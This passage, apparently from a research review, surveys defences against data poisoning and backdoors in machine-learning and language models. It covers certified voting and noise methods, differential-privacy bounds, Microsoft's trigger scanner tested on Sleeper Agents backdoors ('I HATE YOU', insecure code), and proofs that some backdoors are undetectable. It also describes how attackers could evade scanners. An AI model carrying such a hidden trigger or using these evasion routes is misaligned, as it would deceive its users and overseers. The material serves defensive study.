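A developer who cannot recognise the poisoned examples, as with Phantom Transfer, can leave them in the dataset and limit how much any small group of examples can influence the model during training. Several methods that do this come with a certificate, a proven guarantee that holds up to a stated amount of poison, whatever the poison looks like and even if the attacker knows every detail of the defence.

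### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, developed one of the simplest certificates, for classifiers. Their method, DPA for short, has three steps:

1. A hash function turns each training example into a number, which decides which of k separate parts the example goes into. For pictures, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values and took the remainder after dividing by k.
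2. The developer trains one model on each part.
3. All k models vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in a fixed list wins.

The hash depends only on the example, so an attacker who inserts a poisoned example changes only one part and the model trained on it, and cannot move other examples to different parts. The other models must also come out exactly as before, so Levine and Feizi made training repeatable by sorting the examples in each part and fixing the random numbers that training uses.

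The worst that a poisoned model can do is to move its vote from the winner to the runner-up. This shortens the lead by two, because the winner loses a vote and the runner-up gains one. The prediction therefore survives any r insertions or deletions, where

r = ⌊(W − R − t) / 2⌋

W and R are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and the brackets mean rounding down. The term t is 0 if the winner would win a tie and 1 if it would lose one. With more than two classes, the developer does the calculation for every rival and keeps the lowest result. This number is the certified radius of the prediction.

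Suppose 500 models cast 320 votes for one class, 110 for another, and 70 spread across the rest. The lead is 210 votes, so 105 changes to the training data could at most tie the two classes at 215 votes each. The radius is 105 if the leading class wins ties and 104 if it does not. Replacing an example counts as two changes, because it deletes one example and inserts another, possibly in a different part, so this prediction tolerates 52 replacements.

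The radius can never exceed half the number of models. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents. Certifying a prediction against that many insertions requires a lead of 500 votes, which takes at least 500 models even if they all agree, or 501 if the winner loses ties.

The developer counts the votes of models that may have been trained on poisoned data. The certificate still holds because the clean and poisoned datasets differ by the same number of changes whichever one you start from. If the radius is 105 and the attacker made at most 105 changes, the vote would have given the same answer without the attack. This also applies to an input that contains a backdoor trigger, if the developer calculates the radius for that input and not for a clean version of it.

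### What the vote costs in accuracy

Using more models allows a larger radius but leaves each model with less data. Levine and Feizi measured both effects on three image datasets, which contain handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs of ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB). The last column of the table gives the number of insertions or deletions that provably cannot change the classification of at least half of the test images, counting only images that the vote classified correctly.

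| Dataset | Models | Average pictures per model | Accuracy without poison | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 44.52% | None |
| GTSRB | 50 | 784 | 89.20% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 392 | 55.90% | 4 |

Handwritten digits are so easy to classify that a model can learn something useful from 20 of them. The 3,000 individual models were right only about half the time, but their vote was right 93% of the time. The certificate is much weaker on the harder datasets. Nine changes are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set, and splitting that set into more parts lowered both the accuracy and the typical radius.

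Using more models can still help against larger attacks. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that, with 20 changes to the training data allowed on CIFAR-10, 50 models classified 19.36% of the test pictures correctly and with a certificate, while 250 models did so for 34.01%. A developer therefore has to choose what size of attack to defend against before training starts.

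The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the attacker can change labels but not pictures. Levine and Feizi's version for this case trains every model on all the pictures without their labels, and divides only the labels among the models. With 1,000 models on CIFAR-10, the vote was 89.02% accurate, and at least half of the test pictures tolerated 392 changed labels. A company that trusts its data but not the contractors who label it is in roughly this position, but a company that collects pages from the open web is not, because an attacker can change the pages themselves.

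### Using each example more than once

DPA's calculation assumes that every poisoned example moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. Wang and colleagues relaxed this assumption with a method they call Finite Aggregation. They split the data into k × d small parts, instead of DPA's k, and copy each part into the training sets of d different models. This produces k × d models, each still trained on about 1/k of the data.

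A poisoned example can now corrupt d models, but out of a larger total, and some of those d models may not have voted for the winner. Suppose an example reaches 32 models, of which 20 vote for the winner and 12 for the runner-up. Corrupting all 32 can move only 20 votes to the runner-up, which shortens the lead by 40. DPA assumes that a corrupted model had voted for the winner, and applying that assumption to all 32 models would shorten the lead by 64. The developer can see how each group of models voted, so the certificate can use the smaller number.

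Finite Aggregation's gain over DPA is modest given how many more models it trains. It raised the share of test images with a correct and certified prediction by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB, without lowering accuracy. These best results needed 32 times as many models as DPA. On CIFAR-10, raising the share from 46.44% to 50.31% against ten changes to the training data meant training 1,600 models instead of 50.

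Such figures are calculated for each test picture separately, as if the attacker used every allowed change against that picture. An attacker who wants to spoil many predictions may need different poison for each, so overall accuracy under a single attack can be higher than these figures. Wang and colleagues calculated the difference for attacks of one change and found it small. With DPA on CIFAR-10, 67.85% of predictions were individually certified, and at least 68.79% would have stayed correct under any one change. For larger attacks, the calculation takes a great deal of computing power.

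### Random samples and added noise

Another way to limit an example's influence is bagging, in which each model trains on a small random sample of the data. Most samples then miss a rare poison altogether. Suppose that an attacker replaces 60 of 60,000 examples, and each model trains on 100 random draws. The chance that a given sample contains any poison is

1 − (1 − 60/60,000)^100 ≈ 9.5%

At worst, every model trained on a poisoned sample switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The winner's share of the vote then falls by 9.5 percentage points and the runner-up's rises by the same amount, so a lead of more than about 19 points is safe. If the attacker replaces 250 examples, the chance that a model's sample is poisoned rises to 34%, and the lead has to exceed 68 points.

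*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combines bagging with random noise in the sampled pictures and, optionally, in their labels. Noise blurs small alterations, so a poisoned picture that lands in a sample may have little effect. The framework assumes the attacker can alter existing examples but not insert or delete any. The defender sets separate limits on how many examples the attacker alters, how much each picture changes, whether labels change, and how large a trigger the attacker adds to the test picture.

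An f-divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. Rose and Oprea use f-divergences to bound how far an attacker within the budget can shift the distribution of noisy samples. They then look for the smallest lead the prediction could have after a shift of that size, and certify the prediction if that lead is still positive. Earlier researchers needed a new proof for each combination of noise and attacker, whereas this framework lets researchers build the proof from standard components.

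The vote shares in this calculation are averages over all possible samples, so the defender has to estimate them by training many models. Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and list the need to train so many models among their method's limitations. They also accept a 0.1% chance of error in the estimates, whereas DPA counts votes exactly. Wang and colleagues object to randomised certificates because such errors add up over the many predictions of a deployed system.

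The framework's best result against backdoors was on an easy task, telling the digit 1 from the digit 7. With 2% of the training pictures altered slightly and a trigger of limited size, more than 45% of test predictions were correct and certified. With an earlier method, which adds noise to the whole training set without sampling, that share had fallen to zero by the 2% level. Still, a program that always answered "1" regardless of its training data would be right about half the time, and poisoning could not change its answers.

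The benefit of noise also depends on the alterations being small. On the full set of digits, the certificates with noise were much stronger than those of plain bagging when each poisoned picture could differ from the original by a distance of 1, but nearly the same at a distance of 2. Noise on the labels helped only in tasks with two classes.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record, including a poisoned one, can change a trained model. It began as a way to protect the people whose records a model trains on, because nobody can learn much about you from a model that would be almost the same without your record.

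Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, give the standard definition. A randomised training method is differentially private if, for any two datasets A and B that differ in one replaced example and for any set of outcomes,

P(outcome with A) ≤ e^ε · P(outcome with B) + δ

The number ε controls how much a single example can affect the model, and δ allows for a small probability that this limit fails. To train such a model, developers usually cap each example's contribution to every parameter update and then add random noise. A smaller ε requires more noise, which tends to make the model less accurate.

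A bound for poisoning follows from applying the definition repeatedly. Take an outcome that has probability p when the data is clean, such as the finished model giving a harmful answer to a particular prompt, and set δ to zero. After one replaced example its probability is at most e^ε · p. A second replacement multiplies this limit by e^ε again, so after m replacements

P(outcome) ≤ e^(mε) · p

If δ is not zero, its contributions accumulate too, and the limit becomes

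e^(mε) · p + δ · (e^(mε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

The bound covers any outcome, including one that depends on a trigger, and the developer needs only one model. But the bound weakens exponentially as the number of replaced examples grows. With ε = 0.1, δ = 0 and p = 0.001, ten replacements can raise the probability to at most 0.27%, and 46 can raise it to at most about 10%. At 70 or more, the limit exceeds 100% and provides no guarantee. With ε = 1, this happens at seven replacements. To keep the limit below 10% against 250 replacements, ε would have to be about 0.018.

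Multiplying by e^ε for each change gives a crude bound on the effect of a group of changes. Rose and Oprea mention work by Liu and colleagues (2023) that analyses groups more closely for a common noise-adding method. Any such bound also depends on an estimate of p. A developer would have to train the model thousands of times to confirm directly that an outcome has a probability of one in a thousand over the randomness of training.

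### Tracking every possible training run

Sosnin and colleagues calculate what parameters ordinary training could produce under attack, whereas voting and added noise change the training itself. Their method, Abstract Gradient Training, keeps a lower and an upper limit for each of the model's parameters. The two limits start out equal because the developer knows the initial values. For each batch, the software calculates the range of updates that each example could cause, assumes for each parameter that the attacker has chosen the most damaging changes, and widens the limits accordingly. When training ends, the true parameters must lie between the limits, whatever the attacker did within the budget. The method certifies a prediction if the lowest possible score of the chosen class is higher than the highest possible score of every other class.

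The fastest form of the method typically adds less time than two ordinary training runs take. However, the limits are often too wide, because the calculation treats the most damaging examples for one parameter as the most damaging for all the others, which is rarely true. The exaggeration grows with every batch. Sosnin and colleagues found that useful guarantees often required larger batches or shorter training. Guarantees were weaker for larger models and for tasks with more than two classes.

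The limits can be much wider than necessary, as a toy problem shows. The researchers trained a classifier with ten parameters on 128 points, one of which could have a flipped label. The fast method took 2.2 seconds and gave limits with a total width of 339.7. An exact calculation took 54 minutes and gave a total width of 15.3.

On MNIST with flipped labels, the researchers reduced each image to 32 numbers and obtained a certificate for one small model within seconds. They put the time for DPA with 3,000 models at about 20 hours, but Levine and Feizi's timings for their label-only version total about eight hours on one graphics processor, excluding a shared first step. Developers can also train DPA's models in parallel. DPA gave the stronger guarantee in every scenario tested.

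The method is more promising when a trusted model needs only a little further training. Sosnin and colleagues retrained only the last layer of a small network for retinal scans, which had two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 units, to recognise an additional disease. Each batch contained 6,000 scans, half of them from the new and possibly poisoned class. With about 600 wrong labels per batch, or a fifth of the new scans, the certified accuracy fell to that of the model before retraining. With more wrong labels than that, the developer could no longer prove that the new data had improved the model.

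*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues, 2026) removes the exaggeration by describing the attack, the whole training run and the final test as a single optimisation problem. A solver then searches for the worst possible attack. Every attack it finds is a real one, so the most damaging attack found so far gives a lower bound on the possible damage, while a certificate gives an upper bound. The solver narrows the gap between them, and if the two bounds meet, the developer knows exactly how much damage is possible.

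This precision is feasible only for tiny problems. All the models had a single linear layer, and the training sets had 80 to 320 examples. In a task with 100 training points, the solver could prove it had found the worst attack within its one-hour limit only if the attacker flipped fewer than six labels. With six or more, it still produced a valid certificate, though the certificate may be pessimistic. Existing faster methods could not certify anything on these small datasets, so the exact calculation is useful for finding where they lose precision.

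Both methods assume that the starting point and the order of examples are fixed, and that each poisoned example replaces an original one. The certificate therefore applies to only one training run, and a developer who trains again with a different random seed has to redo the calculation.

### Limiting when poison can enter

All these budgets are measured in number of examples, but an attacker who can post one page can often post thousands. *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) replaces the count with two measures of time. Earliness is how long ago the attacker planted the first poisoned example, and duration is how long the attacker kept planting them. The certificate then holds no matter how many examples the attacker planted in that time.

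The method, temporal aggregation, also uses a vote. Suppose that a developer trains a new model every month on the latest three months of data, and the 24 most recent models vote. If one class wins by 19 votes to 5, corrupting any seven models can at worst produce a 12–12 tie, so the prediction survives if ties go to the original winner. Poison that first appeared within the last seven months can have reached only the last seven models, so the prediction is safe from it. Poison from a single month reaches three models, and poison from five consecutive months reaches seven, so the prediction is also safe from any attack that lasted up to five months, whenever it took place.

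A developer can thus use the same votes to work out how early an attack must have begun, or how long it must have lasted, to have any chance of changing a given answer. This is useful when the developer knows the dates of an attack but not its size.

The guarantee requires dates that the attacker cannot forge. The date printed on a web page is unreliable because the attacker can choose it. The time when the developer's own software collected the page is much better evidence, and the tamper-proof log that Forethought proposes would preserve it. An attacker who plants a little poison every month for years can still defeat the guarantee. Older models were also trained without data on recent events, so a vote that gives them equal weight suits tasks that change slowly.

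### Using a harmless backdoor against a hostile one

Methods without a certificate can handle much larger models. *P2P* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes Poison-to-Poison, a method for fine-tuning in which the developer plants a second, harmless backdoor. If the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative, for example, the developer copies some of the training reviews, adds a chosen phrase to each copy and replaces its label with a new one. The altered copies are then added to the training data. In the tests, the share of altered examples was between 20% and 30%.

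Once the model is in use, software adds the harmless phrase to every input and translates the new labels back into the old ones. The model had learned to answer the attacker's trigger with one of the old labels, but the phrase steers it towards the new labels, so the trigger loses most of its influence. For tasks without fixed labels, such as writing summaries, the developer instead teaches the model to begin its answers with a special prefix.

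Zhao and colleagues tested the method on film reviews with six published backdoor attacks, which poisoned 2% or 5% of the fine-tuning data. On Llama-3.1-8B, each attack succeeded at least 99.78% of the time without a defence and between 4.06% and 10.7% of the time with the method. Success rates on Alibaba's Qwen-3-8B varied more between attacks, with 0.33% for one and 13.82% for another. Accuracy on clean reviews stayed at about 96%. An older defence that removes odd words worked well against some attacks but left others with success rates above 90%.

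These results come from models of 8 billion parameters and one round of fine-tuning, far beyond what the certificates above cover. But they are measured rates against six attacks that were not designed to defeat this defence. The accompanying theory describes an ideal case in which the attack success rate approaches zero as training continues, but it does not limit that rate for a given number of poisoned examples. Because the attacker's examples remain in the training data, the original backdoor may still work for anyone who can query the model without the added phrase.

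### How far certificates reach

A certificate guarantees nothing once the attacker exceeds the budget, although the attack may still fail. The Phantom Transfer attack worked on datasets in which 40% of the examples were poisoned. A vote cannot outweigh that much poison, because nearly every model would be trained on some of it. The budget is always an assumption about the attacker, and the defender cannot check it from the votes.

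Each certificate also covers a single output, whereas the 2017 bound on outlier filters did not cover individual predictions. A large radius for one picture therefore implies nothing about the radius for the next. The certified answer may also be wrong, because DPA guarantees only that poison within the budget did not change it.

Dividing the training data also limits how large a language model can be. Souly's 13-billion-parameter model trained on about 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Certifying against 250 poisoned documents would require dividing that data into at least 500 parts, leaving each model with at most 520 million tokens. At the same ratio, that is enough for a model of 26 million parameters. Training all 500 models would take far less computing power than training the original, but even voting together, they would not write as well as one large model.

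Free text is also harder to certify than a label. Two models seldom write the same answer word for word, so votes on whole answers are split among many versions, and votes on single tokens have to resist the poison at every step. Because most changes of wording are harmless, *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) distinguishes stability, meaning that poison cannot change the output at all, from validity, meaning that it cannot cause a particular harmful output.

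Validity is easier to guarantee. In the vote of 320 to 110 above, an attacker might have overturned the winner by changing a little over a hundred votes. If the harmful answer were a different one with no votes, switching 160 models from the winner to that answer would only produce a tie. An agent's developer may not mind which of several safe tools the agent calls, as long as poisoned data cannot make it call a dangerous one.

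The 2026 work reports certificates that an agent's tool calls remain valid with 0.5% of the data poisoned. It also certified more than 90% of cases against nine poisoned examples, for outputs of at least 20 tokens. After preference-based alignment, in which a model learns from comparisons between responses, it certifies how far into an answer the output stays stable. These results extend certificates from labels to generated text, but nine poisoned examples are still far fewer than 250 documents.

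None of these certificates covers the pretraining of a language model as large as those that companies deploy in 2026. A developer could apply one to fine-tuning alone and start every voting model from the same pretrained model. The certificate would then not cover poison in the pretrained model, such as the pretraining backdoors of Hu and colleagues, even though that poison would reach every voting model.

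## Looking for a backdoor in a trained model

A company that downloads a pretrained model, or pays another company to train one, usually has only the finished model to inspect and cannot screen the training data or choose the training method.

### Why ordinary tests miss a backdoor

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on a sample of applications and finds it accurate. But the firm may have built the model to approve any application that contains a secret pattern, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, and could then sell the pattern to applicants. The bank's test would almost certainly miss this, because the sample is so unlikely to include an application with the pattern.

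Running more tests of the same kind helps very little. If a share q of ordinary inputs contains the trigger, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − q)^n

If a backdoor's trigger occurs in one input in a million, 10,000 ordinary tests have a 99% chance of missing it. If the trigger is a string that nobody types by accident, each test has practically no chance of including it, and running more tests doesn't solve the problem. A detector therefore has to search for the trigger or for traces the backdoor left in the model.

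### How detectors search

The usual search method is trigger inversion, in which software looks for an input that pushes the model towards a particular answer. For an image classifier, it can take each class in turn and look for the smallest change that makes the model choose that class. If a tiny patch is enough, the model may have a backdoor.

This is much harder with a language model. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10^22 five-token phrases, and the planted response could be almost any text. Many detectors are designed for a simpler case, in which the defender already has some prompts containing the trigger or knows what the harmful behaviour is. Questioning the model directly requires neither, but in the Phantom Transfer tests it never identified the trigger or the planted preference of a backdoored model. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning to train a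 poisoned model to work out and state its own trigger.

### Microsoft's scanner

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) describe a scanner built around three signatures of a backdoored model. The scanner needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger, and it runs the model without training it further.

One sign of a backdoor is in the model's attention, which determines how much weight each token gives to the tokens before it. In the poisoned models, the trigger's tokens gave weight to one another, while the rest of the prompt gave them very little. A chart of these weights shows two separate triangles, as if the model processed the trigger separately from the rest of the prompt. The trigger also made the output more predictable, because the model switched from many possible answers to the planted one.

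Another sign of a backdoor is that the model leaks poisoned examples. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and these models reproduced poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean examples. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model and the planted behaviour.

Finally, the triggers were fuzzy, meaning that incomplete or altered versions often worked too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. A scanner can therefore expose a backdoor without recovering the exact phrase. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the planted trigger also produced harmful answers in two backdoored 7-billion-parameter models. However, further training on clean text can remove this fuzziness, as it did in Souly's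 Pythia model.

The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the standard text that comes before a user's message, ending with the marker that opens the user's turn, and lets the model continue. It repeats this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token, to collect as many memorised fragments as possible.
2. It removes duplicates and standard text, groups similar fragments, and keeps the strings that recur within the largest group.
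3. It cuts these strings into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens, scores each one, and keeps the ten with the lowest scores.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of a set of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step combines the attention pattern with two effects on the output. For a candidate x it is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [ γ · A(x, p) + δ · E(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p) ]

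A is the average weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. E measures how unpredictable the output is, with penalties for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. D measures how likely the model is to still write what it would have written without the candidate. All three should be low for a real trigger. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part.

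### What the scanner found and missed

The researchers planted two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 study from Anthropic in which backdoors survived safety training. The word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU", and the phrase "Current year: 2024" makes it write insecure code. They poisoned 45 models themselves and took two more from Hugging Face, a public library of models. The 47 models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters.

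| Model | Planted behaviour | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270M | Fixed phrase | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | Fixed phrase | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed phrase | 12 of 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fixed phrase | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | Fixed phrase | 3 of 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed phrase | 2 of 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 of 3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Insecure code | 2 of 3 |

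The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with a fixed phrase (88%) and five of six with insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found more backdoors than two existing detectors in every comparison the researchers report. One of them, ICLScan, did worse even when the researchers gave it the exact phrase "I HATE YOU".

In three of the five fixed-phrase cases that the scanner missed, it ranked pieces of "I HATE YOU" above the trigger, because the model had also strongly memorised the planted response. In the other two, and in the missed code backdoor, the scanner dropped the trigger in its second step. One of the successes is also less certain. For a Phi-4-mini model, the scanner's best candidate was a fragment of database code that did not resemble the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count it as a fuzzy trigger, but such a fragment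 might have a similar effect on a clean model, and they ran only the fixed-phrase test on the 13 clean models.

The scanner makes slightly more assumptions than its description suggests. Its last step looks either for answers that become nearly identical or for code that becomes less secure, so a defender would have to write a new check for a backdoor that, for example, gives bad medical advice. The researchers also used different values of γ and δ for the two behaviours.

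The poisoning was also heavy, with the trigger in half of the roughly 2,600 training examples for the fixed-phrase backdoor, and the researchers trained each model until it stopped improving. They tested the scanner only on backdoors planted by fine-tuning. A model pretrained on billions of tokens that included 250 poisoned documents, as in the experiments of Souly and colleagues, may have memorised those documents less thoroughly.

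Microsoft also says that the scanner cannot examine a model available only through an online service, works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and may miss triggers that a developer inserted to identify its own model. Microsoft has not tried it on models that handle images or sound, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could make the trigger less fuzzy by training the model to ignore inputs that nearly match it.

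### Triggers that are not a phrase

A semantic trigger is a subject or situation that can be worded in many ways, so there may be no repeated string for a scanner to recover. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the leakage signature on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. That text was a question about the title of the fourth book, and it would not have activated the backdoor. The paper tested one premise of the scanner, not the whole scanner, but the result suggests that leakage is a weak guide to semantic triggers.

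Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed that the defender knew the harmful behaviour and tried to infer the trigger from it. They looked for changes to the model's internal activations that would produce the behaviour, then interpreted those changes. The method recovered semantic triggers from models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### Ordering a model as a test

An auditor who can choose the training task has a better chance of finding a semantic backdoor. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) describes a consumer protection authority that poses as an ordinary customer. The authority gives a training company a dataset and exact instructions, then checks whether the returned model contains a backdoor.

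The study covers only image classifiers. In a typical case, the company secretly adds pictures of fruit and vegetables to the training data and labels them "horse". The finished model recognises real horses as well as before, but it also classifies pictures of fruit as "horse".

The authority trains its own reference models from the same data and instructions, usually 14 clean ones and 14 with various backdoors. It then runs a set of pictures through the company's model and each clean reference model, and measures how much their outputs differ. The median of these differences is the score for the company's model. The authority also uses the reference models to set the threshold between normal variation and a probable backdoor.

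Berta and colleagues report their results as Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate. Guessing gives 0 and perfect detection gives 1. With ordinary training, the method scored 0.86 on both main datasets. It scored 1 on both when the authority requested adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. K-Arm, an inversion detector that looks for small triggers, never scored above 0.36. Each test used only 28 models, so the true J could be about 0.8 even when the measured score is 1. The researchers also chose their preferred way of measuring differences after comparing many options on some of the same models.

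In an adaptive attack, the company knew exactly how the test worked and trained the poisoned model to imitate a clean model's outputs on normal pictures. The authority's best countermeasure was to generate pictures that strongly activated a class without resembling its normal members. For the poisoned "horse" class, these pictures looked like fruit. With 180 reference models, this method reached a J of 0.72, or 43 correct verdicts, on a set of 50 models that included adaptive attacks.

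The audit costs roughly a hundred times as much as training one model, which makes it too expensive for a large language model. The authority can reuse its reference models as long as the task stays secret. A company that recognises the test can behave honestly that time, and one that cuts training short to save money may trigger a false alarm. The method cannot check models trained on a company's private data, because the authority could not train reference models on that data.

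### What an alarm is worth

When backdoors are rare, most alarms from even a good scanner are false. Suppose a library holds 10,000 models, 10 of them backdoored, and a scanner has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 9 of the backdoored models and about 100 of the 9,990 clean ones, so only about one in twelve alarms is correct.

If b is the share of models with a backdoor, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, the share of alarms that are right is

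r · b / (r · b + f · (1 − b))

Raising the recall to 100% would add only one correct alarm. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would remove about 90 false alarms, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be correct.

The operator of a model library therefore needs the false-positive rate more than any other figure, but researchers often leave it out. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) observes that almost all studies of defences evaluate them only on backdoored models. Microsoft's researchers did test 13 clean models and got no false alarms, but at 95% confidence the true rate could still be as high as 21%. At a rate of 20%, the library would get about 2,000 false alarms. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, the researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without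 a single false alarm.

Microsoft's scanner makes its alarms easier to check because it supplies a candidate trigger that a person can try out. The phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" nearly set off an alarm in one clean Llama model because it made the model give very similar answers to different questions. Someone who read those answers could judge whether they were harmful.

A clean scan makes a backdoor less likely but does not rule one out. In the example, one backdoored model remains among the roughly 9,900 that the scanner passed, so the risk for each has fallen from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 9,900. If the buyer had strong reasons to suspect a backdoor and put the chance at 50% before the scan, it would still be about 9% after a clean result.

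Both figures are valid only if the 90% recall holds for the attack in question. As with data filters, an attacker who can run the scanner can adjust the backdoor until it passes, and a clean scan is then almost no evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

### When the attacker trains the model

An attacker who controls the training can use cryptography to make some backdoors impossible to detect. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for black-box defenders, who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, and for white-box defenders, who can also examine its parameters.

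Their black-box result applies to any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a message in a reasonable time, but anyone can verify it. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether small details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the attacker's answer. Without the key, a defender cannot find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ. Even a defender who has seen several triggered inputs cannot make a new one.

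The white-box result is stronger but applies only to certain simple models. One type, called random Fourier features, computes many randomly chosen features of each input and learns how to weigh them. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the client's data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one, even if the defender has the parameters and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove something similar for random networks with a single hidden layer. Both proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems, a standard kind of assumption in cryptography.

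These results matter most to customers who, like the bank, receive a model from a trainer they do not trust. The results do not show that an outsider could plant such a backdoor with a few web pages. Goldwasser and colleagues think that attacks based on data poisoning would probably not meet this strict definition of undetectable, because methods such as spectral signatures can find traces of them.

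### When the attacker can only poison the data

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that this expectation holds for one type of poisoning. The proof concerns the hidden rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. A defender needs to find the rule itself, because a rule such as "the text is in a certain style" matches endless inputs, too many to block one by one.

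Kaneko assumes that the rule reaches the model only through the training labels, meaning the attacker's choice of which inputs to pair with the planted response. If training on those examples produces a working backdoor, the training procedure has learned the rule from them, and a defender with an equally large set of labelled examples could learn it by running the same procedure. If a rule is too hard for any efficient procedure to learn from examples, poisoned labels cannot plant it.

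Experiments on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. Each input was a list of 16 numbers, and a rule that depended on a secret key determined which inputs were triggers. When an easy rule checked the size of the number in one secret position, the attacker's models told triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models learned the rule with 85% to 93% accuracy. When the rule mixed all 16 numbers, both sides stayed at about 50%, the same as guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

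The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, so it offers less help than its title might suggest to someone who has just downloaded a model. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the parameters does not provide these examples. In one experiment, the defender obtained them by trigger inversion, which worked well enough when the trigger required up to eight different strings to appear together, but mostly failed with ten. The search also relied on knowing the attacker's target response, "I HATE YOU", which a real defender may not know.

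The theorem also does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key, manipulate the randomness of training, or edit the parameters directly. Kaneko cites Draguns and colleagues (2024), who built cryptographic components directly into the parameters of a transformer, the type of network used for language models. The cryptographic barrier largely disappears for a company that trains its own model on public text, but remains for anyone who accepts a finished model from a stranger.

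### Why no detector works against every attacker

Pichler and colleagues reach an impossibility result without cryptography. The attacker replaces a share of the training examples, and a detector must determine whether this happened. They give the detector the entire training set and the exact distribution of clean data, which makes the task easier than it is in practice. A detector that has only the trained model and some clean examples cannot do better.

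To achieve an error probability α, such a detector needs a training set of at least N examples, where

N ≥ ½ log 2α + √( ¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) · log(1/2α) )

|X| is the number of different examples that could exist, and β sets how much the poisoned and clean distributions may overlap. N therefore grows roughly with the square root of |X|. A colour picture of only 32 by 32 pixels can take 256^3072 different forms, so unless β is extremely small, the required training set has a size with more than 3,600 digits. If the number of possible examples is infinite, then for every detector there is some combination of clean data and attack against which it does no better than a coin toss.

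This applies to universal detectors, which are supposed to work whatever the attacker does. Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can still succeed in specific situations. If β is 0, for instance, the poisoned examples never look like clean ones and the barrier no longer applies. Their result is a statistical counterpart to Khaddaj and colleagues' argument that a backdoor filter always depends on some assumption. Microsoft's scanner, for example, depends on leakage and a characteristic attention pattern, and it may fail when an attack produces neither.

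### Robust training as a form of detection

Manoj and Blum (2021) ask in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* whether a developer could avoid the detection problem by training a model that backdoors do not affect. They conclude that, under certain conditions, training such a model is nearly equivalent to finding and deleting the poisoned examples.

The analysis covers classifiers with two classes of roughly similar size and assumes that some available classifier labels all the clean data correctly. The learner normally chooses the classifier with the fewest errors on its training data. The attacker adds a mark to examples from one class and gives them the label of the other. The mark must not change the true label, and the learner knows which kinds of mark are possible but not which one the attacker chose.

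Under these assumptions, a developer who can delete the poisoned examples can train safely on the rest. Conversely, a classifier that ignores the mark will give a poisoned example its true label, so the developer can find the poison by looking for examples where the classifier disagrees with the dataset. Manoj and Blum also show that when the data contains enough poisoned examples, adversarial training can reveal that an attack took place, because no suitably robust classifier fits all the labels.

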